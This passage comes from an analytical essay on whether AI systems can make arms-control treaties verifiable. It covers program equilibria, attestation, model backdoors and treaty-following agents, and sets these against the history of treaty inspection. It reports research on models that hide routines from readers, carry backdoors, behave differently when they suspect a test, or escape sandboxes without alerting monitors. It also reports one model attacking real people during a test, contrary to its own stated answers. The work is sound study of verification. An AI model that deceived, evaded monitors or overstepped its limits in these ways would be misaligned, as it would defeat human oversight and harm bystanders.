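A program can also predict what its rival will do by simulating it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) studied a program that runs the other one and copies what it does. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. To prevent this, the program has a small probability ε of complying without running a simulation. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that complies in this way, and every program above it copies that choice. With ε at 5 percent, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

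This leaves a small opening for exploitation. A rival that always arms would get

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15,

which is slightly more than 1 but far less than the 3 it would get by complying. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It fails against a program that can distinguish a simulation from the real decision, because that program can comply in the simulation and then arm.

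### Readable code supports bad agreements too

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A submits a program that always arms, B can do no better than submit one too, so the arms race remains an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to the one for repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Each program checks whether everyone has submitted the agreed text. If so, the programs carry out the agreement. If one player has submitted something else, the others' programs make the moves that hurt that player most.

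In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state can always guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by arming. Suppose a treaty requires B always to comply but lets A arm 60 percent of the time. A gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 on average, and B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B can get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so this unfair treaty is an equilibrium, as is the treaty that gives each state 3.

The same theorem implies that no program equilibrium in Deadlock has both states always complying, because each can guarantee itself 3 by arming but gets only 1 if both comply. So letting states read each other's code doesn't answer Gray's objection if hostile states really prefer an arms race.

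Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to agreements in which the players draw lots together. In one of their games, two players each get 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. The best fair agreement is to toss a coin for the 10, which gives each player 5 on average. Programs that randomise separately can give each player at most 3.125 on average, because sometimes both fight or neither does.

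The two players can toss the coin without a referee. Each submits a sealed 1 or 2, and the first player wins if the numbers match. Otherwise, the second wins. If one player chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. The loser's commitment device then gives way automatically. This would answer Powell's objection to lotteries, but only if the loser can't switch off the device.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many possible equilibria, the players need a great deal of coordination. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium they will choose.

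### How much does each side need to see?

Rival states would probably see only part of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

One of these proofs shows that when an arm-by-default program meets a comply-by-default program with the same search limit, the first arms and the second complies. Critch and colleagues had guessed this but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "comply" and "arm" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each of these programs into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The arm-by-default program never complies with a rival that arms, so it must be the one that arms. With the payoffs used here,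 its owner gets 4 and the other state gets 0.

The Lean proofs also refuted a worked example in Critch and colleagues' paper. If specialists can misjudge programs only a few lines long, governments would be unwise to rely on larger ones without machine-checked proofs. Even machine-checked proofs leave some match-ups unresolved, because the outcome depends on how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail.

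In the model of partial transparency, a program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of its rival's code. It complies if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold that is higher for more cautious programs. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the rival's identity that the available information removes. It ranges from 0, when the information reveals nothing about the rival, to 1, when it identifies the rival exactly.

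Duclaux and colleagues tested eight small programs in the same Prisoner's Dilemma as here, except that every payoff was lower by 1, which doesn't affect the incentives. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, the game had equilibria with cooperation 100, 61 and 0 percent of the time, but every simulated population ended in complete cooperation.

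With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. When programs had a caution level of α = 0.8 and received information about their rivals' behaviour, both sides defected in every equilibrium at transparency t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code similarity.

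A treaty can't rely on the amount of code each side discloses, because the kind of information matters too. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides arm. Suppose inspectors run a rival's AI on a fixed set of tests. If its owner can substitute a system that behaves differently only outside those tests, passing them gives no reason to trust it.

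The exact thresholds probably mean little for real treaties. They depend on eight hand-picked programs. The simulations also match members of large populations at random, whereas a treaty between great powers may involve only two parties that choose deliberately. Duclaux and colleagues had to assume the outcomes of two unresolved match-ups. With the opposite outcomes, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. They also have not proved that more transparency always helps.

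### When AI models write and read the programs

Parties may be able to read each other's code without formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which can make mistakes but can also handle code that no proof system could.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well 12 models could read such programs. The models saw 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84 percent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

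In principle, this is already accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose a state complies whenever its AI reads the rival's program as compliant, and that the AI is right with probability r about either kind of program. A rival whose program complies gets 3r on average. A rival whose program arms gets

4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r.

The rival does better by complying once r is above two thirds. With r at 88 percent, it gets 2.64 by complying and 1.36 by arming. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool an AI. A state that planned to cheat would look for code that its rival's AI would misread.

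In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a Chinese model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other in two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can gain points by taking their opponent's coins. The model received one of three instructions: maximise its score cooperatively, use deception where it helped, or simply maximise its score. Each pairing played ten matches, with new programs for each match, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

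Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those written under the deceptive instruction tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Those written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended themselves and rarely tried to exploit their opponents. Those written simply to maximise their score did some of both. After the first match, only 9.9 percent of programs showed no sign of responding to the opponent's previous program.

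Deception brought little advantage on average. In simulated competition between the three types, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always won.

A program might mislead its readers. In one Coin Game case, the model's plan was to hide a routine for predicting its opponent's next move behind harmless-looking names and to add an unused decoy function. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the hidden routine.

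The experiment is weak evidence about one-shot agreements, because each match of the Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds and the programs could retaliate. They used the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on the history of play. The same problem affects a smaller test in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar code. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves without identical text, but the instructions also encouraged them to start by cooperating.

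*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) suggests that the programs in such games could also be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Glass tried something similar in 2026, with nine strategies in plain English. In each round, one player could split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what that player would do. The highest-scoring strategy was to share only with those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last.

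Players gave up little by cooperating in this game. With a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The players also relied on the same AI to interpret every strategy, and rival states might not accept a common interpreter. When two players each promised to share only if the other would, their promises allowed either both to share or both to take, and the AI chose sharing.

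The strategies in second and third place both supported cooperation but took from each other. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to takers, and the other refused to share with anyone who would take from a player who always shared. Each rule required behaviour that the other punished, so they would have clashed however well the AI had read them.

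## Can a state prove what its AI will do?

Programs that read each other before acting can sustain cooperation, but only if each reads the program that will make the decision. B could show A a program that complies with every compliant partner, then connect a different one to its missiles. A would comply, B would arm, and B would get 4 while A got 0. The cooperation proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that the code shown is the code that runs.

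### Is this the real program?

B could let A read and copy the program directly from the machine that controls the missiles. But A still wouldn't know whether B kept another version elsewhere, perhaps on a computer that stays offline until some event switches it on. Handing over a copy is also dangerous for B, because A could search it for weaknesses or use it. Both states would prefer evidence that doesn't require B to hand over a copy.

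Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence about the software it is running, is the usual proposal. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and certifies the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one takes the secret key.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads, which can include the weights of an AI model.
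3. The inspector sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version that both sides approved.

The result is a chain of trust, and one bad link breaks it. An intelligence agency that has copied the manufacturer's keys can sign for chips that don't exist. If the first software to load is faulty, every later hash may be false.

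The machine's owner is the hardest attacker to guard against. Companies developed attestation largely for customers who rent computers and worry about hackers or dishonest staff. Under a treaty, the suspect is the state itself, which keeps the machine in its own building and has as much time and equipment as it wants. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the connection between processor and memory in up-to-date Intel and AMD servers. They recovered secret keys, including some used for attestation, which let them forge evidence about what a machine was running. Both companies exclude such physical attacks from what their products are meant to protect against.

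Sealed cases, cameras and resident inspectors would make such attacks harder, but they would bring back the intrusive inspection that attestation was supposed to replace. Like other checks on declared equipment, attestation also cannot reveal a secret machine that can launch missiles. The missiles could be built to accept orders only from machines with a valid signature, but then A would have to inspect the missiles.

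### A genuine copy can still hide something

Even if A knows exactly which model B is running, A may not know what the model will do. The copy-matching program can be written in two sentences, and anyone who reads it can see when it will comply. A large neural network consists of billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule like "arm if the other side arms". Researchers can partly interpret the weights, but they still learn most of what they know about a model's behaviour by testing the model.

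A dishonest builder can exploit this with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. In the simplest case, the trigger is a number with 128 binary digits. Inspectors who ran a trillion random tests a second for a hundred years would have about one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding it.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe one way to alter a model so that it checks each input for a hidden digital signature and misbehaves if it finds a valid one. Only the builder can produce such signatures. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model and the unaltered one give different answers.

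Inspectors who could see inside that model might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It works in certain simple networks whose builders choose many of the weights at random. The cheater draws them from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

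This complicates the proposal that rival states train an AI together. Watching the data and the training code would not reveal the backdoor, because the cheater tampers only with the random numbers. The two sides would also need a source of randomness that neither controls.

The proof for fully visible weights doesn't directly apply to large language models, but cruder backdoors work in them too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training on examples that provoked the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

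MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They used a backdoored model's internal activity to tell almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. But nobody had designed those backdoors to evade this check, whereas a state planning to cheat on a treaty would try to evade it.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this for some simple mathematical functions by combining a suspect model's answers to many random questions. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the kind of model that might run an army.

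### Models that suspect a test

A state that has planted no backdoor still has to show that its AI behaves the same way outside the test, and this is getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines new models before companies release them and describes the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

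*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the tests from 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96 percent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

A model may suspect a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether suspicion changes behavior. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For three other recent Anthropic models, the share was 32 to 36 percent. But cheema complains that the company says little or nothing about which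 way the choices changed, or by how much. A rival state would need to know this, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing the test is poor evidence that it will keep a treaty.

Inspectors could read the model's written reasoning instead, but models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Many questions about whether an order breaks a treaty are probably easier than those problems, so an agent might settle them without leaving any record of its reasoning.

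AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about

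0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent

of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Asking a model what it would do is no better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.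 Other companies' models showed similar results. An inspector who asks an AI what a treaty forbids, and gets the right answer, may therefore learn little about what it will do.

### Agents that put the treaty first

Treaty-following AI would build the treaty promise into the agent itself. The idea comes from law-following AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe law-following AIs in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* as agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They think the case for such agents is strongest in government, because lawsuits and prosecutions already restrain officials only weakly, and an AI agent has no prison sentence or ruined career to fear.

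O'Keefe had earlier argued that agents without such limits would make some agreements impossible. For example, two companies might want to stop racing to build AGI and share the profits instead. One of them fears that the other's AI, told to enrich that company's shareholders, will secretly set up another agent that earns money and sends it directly to them. The money would bypass the company, so there would be nothing to share. The AI might also corrupt any court that heard the dispute. If the first company expects this, it won't sign, even if the second company's managers are honest.

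As a remedy, O'Keefe proposed that both companies use only law-following agents, tell the agents that the agreement binds them, and let a neutral inspector examine how the agents were made. If a term was ambiguous, the reading that restricted the agents more would apply.

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the argument to states. An agent that serves its government but gives no weight to the law might break a treaty without orders if it calculates that its government would benefit. Other governments couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and might assume that someone had. Deliberate cheating would also become easier, because human officials sometimes refuse an order, leak it to the press or worry about sanctions. Experiments have found that machines comply with requests to cheat far more often than people do.

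**How the agent decides.** Suppose a treaty bans attacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to map the weak points of a rival's grid. The agent first looks for clauses that might apply. It then works out their plausible readings and, if the text is unclear, looks up other law or the rulings of a treaty tribunal. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal. To save computing power, it could reserve the full analysis for doubtful cases.

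By default, the agent would follow the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It would have to interpret the treaty in good faith, giving the words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. It must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. If the meaning is still unclear, it can consult records of the negotiations.

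A neutral judge might see mapping a foreign power grid as preparation for an attack, while the government's own lawyer could defend it as ordinary intelligence work. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that when several readings are defensible, governments probably won't deploy agents that ignore their interests. Two countries' agents could then obey the same treaty in different ways. That may be tolerable if the differences are small, but a declining state has reason to worry about a rising one whose agents always choose the reading that suits it best.

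States might also tamper with the evidence that agents use. A pro-Russian network has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn, and tests found leading chatbots repeating false narratives at least a third of the time. A state could plant false records of how the parties had applied a treaty. To counter this, the proposal includes an authenticated archive and a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases so that agents would have guidance before a crisis.

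AI systems already seem fairly good at the legal work. AI-written submissions, entered anonymously in a leading international moot court competition in 2025, earned average to superior scores. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned language models about customary international law, the models could describe the correct method and give plausible answers without having used it. A government would probably object if an AI agent refused its order because of a legal answer reached this way.

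**Who answers for the agent?** International law holds states responsible for what their officials do, but it is less clear about autonomous software, so an agent might break the treaty without any state being legally responsible. An agent might also reason that the treaty doesn't bind it because it never signed the treaty and isn't a state official. *Treaty-Following AI* rejects making agents legal persons under international law, because that would separate them from the states making the commitment. It prefers to treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it, and suggests writing this into the treaty. Existing law gives this approach some support, since the state provides the computers its agents need and can shut the agents down at any time.

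Law-following AI, as O'Keefe and others first proposed it, would instead give agents legal duties but no rights. At the workshop, some participants worried that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. Others doubted that a court could fairly judge an agent that had no right to a defence.

### What treaty-following leaves unproved

If the agents work as intended, an official can no longer order a breach on impulse, and an agent can't commit one on its own. Rivals would have less need to see every order a government gives, but they would have to check that the approved agents are the ones running and that those agents follow the treaty. Fake copies, hidden backdoors and models that recognise when they are being tested all make these checks difficult.

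*Treaty-Following AI* suggests several checks. Inspectors could confirm that nobody has changed the approved weights. They could also measure electricity use to catch an agent doing much more computation than its written reasoning explains. Every agent could also run through a certified server that audits its decisions or blocks forbidden ones.

The server is attractive because states could keep its code short enough to read and use attestation to show that it is in place. It could enforce a simple rule, such as never sending commands to certain addresses. But enforcing a rule like "do not prepare an attack" would require an AI to judge what counts as preparation, so rivals would again have to trust a neural network.

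The whole scheme also depends on reliable AI agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues write that developers don't yet know how to make agents reliably do what their users intend. Treaty-following agents would face a harder test, because they would have to stay reliable through every update, even when their own government is trying to make them misbehave. The agents that help build new models could be instructed to make each successor follow the treaty, but they would need such broad access to government systems that most states would probably refuse.

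The workshop report suggests that perfect obedience by AI agents is probably wrong for many laws. In war, a weapon programmed too cautiously might not fire at a lawful target, leaving its own side's soldiers exposed. A government will therefore want its agents to have some latitude, which its rival may see as a loophole.

### Agents in teams

States would probably run agents in large teams, and even well-trained agents might break a treaty together. For example, one agent might map the power grid, another write the software and a third deliver it. Each may conclude that its own part is legal and that any breach is the others' fault.

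Agents can also persuade each other to make mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which AI models debated a question and often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. This happened even when the more capable models were in the majority. If teammates can talk an agent out of a correct refusal, testing agents one at a time won't show how the team will behave.

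Some systems pass a chain of thought between several models, and each model treats the earlier steps as its own. This can combine the models' strengths, but one compromised model could insert a bad legal argument that the others build on. A team of AI agents could instead leave legal questions to specialised agents that consult only trusted records. This would protect the team from some kinds of planted evidence, but it would make the specialists the obvious target for a government that wanted its agents to find a loophole.

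## Did better inspection make arms-control treaties last?

Great powers have about a century of experience using spies, satellites and human inspectors to check whether rivals are keeping treaties, though they have never relied on AI to do it. If better inspection makes treaties last, the agreements with the most thorough inspection should have lasted longest.

The table below lists twelve agreements, counting the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as one. The years run from the date each took effect until it ended or, if it is still in force, until December 2026.

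| Agreement | Outside checks | Years in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (large warships) | Spies and newspapers | 1923–1936 (13) | Japan gave notice |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests except underground) | Remote sensors | 1963– (63) | Still in force |
| SALT I (long-range missile launchers) | Satellites | 1972–1977 (5) | Expired |
| ABM Treaty (defences against ballistic missiles) | Satellites | 1972–2002 (30) | The United States withdrew |
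| Biological Weapons Convention | None | 1975– (52) | Still in force |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles on land) | Inspectors until 2001 | 1988–2019 (31) | The United States withdrew over a Russian breach |
| Iraq's disarmament after the Gulf War | Very intrusive inspectors, absent 1998–2002 | 1991–2003 (12) | The United States and its allies invaded |
| North Korea's nuclear safeguards | Inspectors at declared sites | 1992–2003 (11) | North Korea withdrew after a breach |
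| START I (long-range nuclear forces) | Inspectors | 1994–2009 (15) | Expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors | 1997– (30) | Still in force |
| New START (long-range nuclear forces) | Inspectors until 2020 | 2011–2026 (15) | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Very intrusive inspectors at nuclear sites | 2016–2018 (2) | The United States left |

The five agreements without inspectors have lasted about 33 years on average, and the seven with them about 17. This difference doesn't establish that inspectors did harm, because the averages don't take into account why the agreements ended.

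### Nine endings

| How it ended | Agreements | Would better detection have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A party left for reasons other than cheating | Naval treaties, ABM Treaty, Iran deal | No |
| It expired | SALT I, START I, New START | No |
| Other states found a breach but couldn't reverse it | INF Treaty, North Korea's safeguards | Perhaps, if it had come years earlier |
| A breach went unnoticed | None | – |
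| War broke out over weapons that no longer existed | Iraq's disarmament | Perhaps |

Better detection might therefore have saved three of the nine at most.

The naval treaties allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan wanted equality, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. It left the Iran deal in May 2018, when Donald Trump thought he could get better terms. In both cases, as Perkovich points out, the other side was complying. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, so better inspection would only have confirmed what Washington already knew. Iran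 stayed within the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them.

New START inspections were particularly regular. Each side could make 18 a year, and the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both made all 18 in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, the two countries had conducted 252 inspections by February 2018, the maximum for seven years. They had also exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about the location and movement of weapons.

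None of this protected the treaty from the war in Ukraine. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and the following February it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently never replied formally, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the next day an American official called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty didn't cover, an "intolerable disadvantage". The official also wanted a future agreement to address China's growing arsenal. Russia broke the treaty by refusing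 inspections, but detecting that violation didn't require better technology.

In the two cases where a breach did help to end the agreement, other governments knew about the breach for years. North Korea's breach came to light in 1992, the first year of inspections, when the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection. The United States considered bombing the country's reactor, but in 1994 it agreed to provide fuel oil and new reactors in return for a freeze. The freeze collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then, in 2006, tested a bomb. Earlier knowledge of the uranium work might have led to a different deal, but the response to the plutonium discovery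 had already shown how few measures other governments were willing to risk, much as Iklé had predicted.

The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014, five years before withdrawing. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, and it isn't clear that extending them would have helped. American inspectors had been stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, but a different company made the banned missile. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have felt that the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. If so, renegotiating the limits might have done more to preserve the treaty than inspecting more factories.

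Detection helped bring one violator back into compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach and took the radar down only after six years of complaints and the arrival of a reforming leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

None of the nine agreements ended because of an unnoticed breach, and it is hard to see how one could, since states don't leave a treaty over cheating they don't know about. But undetected cheating can make a treaty almost worthless. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments began to grasp its scale only after a leading scientist defected in 1989. Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of a nuclear weapons programme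 from the IAEA, which regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared. Better detection would have been very valuable in both cases, though it might have ended the agreements sooner.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use the case to test their theory that inspection can fail because it reveals too much. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It could have proved the suspension by opening every site, but it kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

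Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein mainly feared being overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

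The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They were not reassured by a lack of direct evidence, because Iraq was good at hiding things.

Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if inspection had not threatened the regime, and that this would have prevented the war. The first claim is better supported than the second. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. More time and access might have persuaded Washington not to invade, but only if it was willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power.

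### Treaties that nobody signed

A list of treaties leaves out those that governments discussed but never concluded, where better inspection might have made the most difference. The best-known example is a ban on all nuclear tests. The disagreement in early 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year began partly with a misunderstanding.

Khrushchev had long maintained that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten, and his aide agreed. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of an official history, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19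 December to accept the lower figure, and Kennedy had to explain that the United States had not offered it. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States then lowered its demand from between ten and twelve inspections to ten, and finally to seven.

The gap between three and seven inspections a year may have mattered less than the argument over it. Suppose seismometers picked up 25 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which ones to investigate. If one tremor was a secret bomb test, three inspections would have a 12 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 28 percent chance. If five were bomb tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50 and 84 percent. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection and punishment exceeds one third. If detection always led to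 punishment, neither three nor seven inspections would deter a single test in this example, but either would deter a series of five. This fits Daley's view that both numbers were political judgements.

In 1962 Soviet and American scientists also endorsed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors and little else. Kennedy's scientists wanted far more than the two or three Khrushchev suggested, and thought inspectors would still be necessary because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

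As the IAEA recounts, the United States and Britain offered two treaties in August 1962. One would have banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, while the other exempted underground tests and needed no inspectors. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even two or three inspections, so the negotiators turned to the treaty that needed no inspectors. They signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. The American government was already preparing more powerful underground tests.

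Some of these tests later leaked radioactive material across borders, which may have broken the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) describes an understanding that spared both superpowers public criticism over the leaks. The treaty therefore lasted partly because its scope was narrow and partly because its parties were willing to overlook possible violations.

Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor the naval treaties well enough. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Inspection could have worked, and the Allies had used it to monitor Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want France to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which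 one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and the United States worried about what Japan might learn about the defences of the Philippines. The powers could instead have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made cheating easier to see, but that would have severely disrupted civilian life.

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, but eight years later they signed SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. They suggest that satellites and electronic eavesdropping may also explain why most arms-control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. If so, AI might make new treaties possible by improving the analysis of satellite images, even if states admit no inspectors.

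Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty, because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspection of just one missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. This was an early form of leak-free inspection, and the two sides reached a deal even though both knew that some violations might go unnoticed.

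Coe and Vaynman's cases come from very different periods, and the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But the cases don't fully separate the effects of inspection from those of politics. The Soviet leadership changed its mind partly because it decided the generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Better inspection methods may have made the INF deal possible, or leaders who already wanted a deal may have become less afraid of inspectors.

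### Agreements between enemies

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and asks why states sometimes insist on inspectors and sometimes accept each side's reports on itself. Vaynman argues that the choice depends on how sure a state is about its rival.

A numerical example shows the reasoning. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 2 more to a state than an arms race. If the rival cheats, the state loses 3 under an informal understanding, 1.5 under a treaty with self-reporting, and 0.5 under a treaty with inspectors, because it finds out sooner. Self-reporting costs 0.2 and inspection 0.5, including the value of any secrets they expose. If the rival cheats with probability p, a treaty with inspectors is worth

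2(1 − p) − 0.5p − 0.5

more than an arms race. The three options compare as follows, with negative numbers meaning that the state would rather arm.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal understanding | Treaty with self-reporting | Treaty with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
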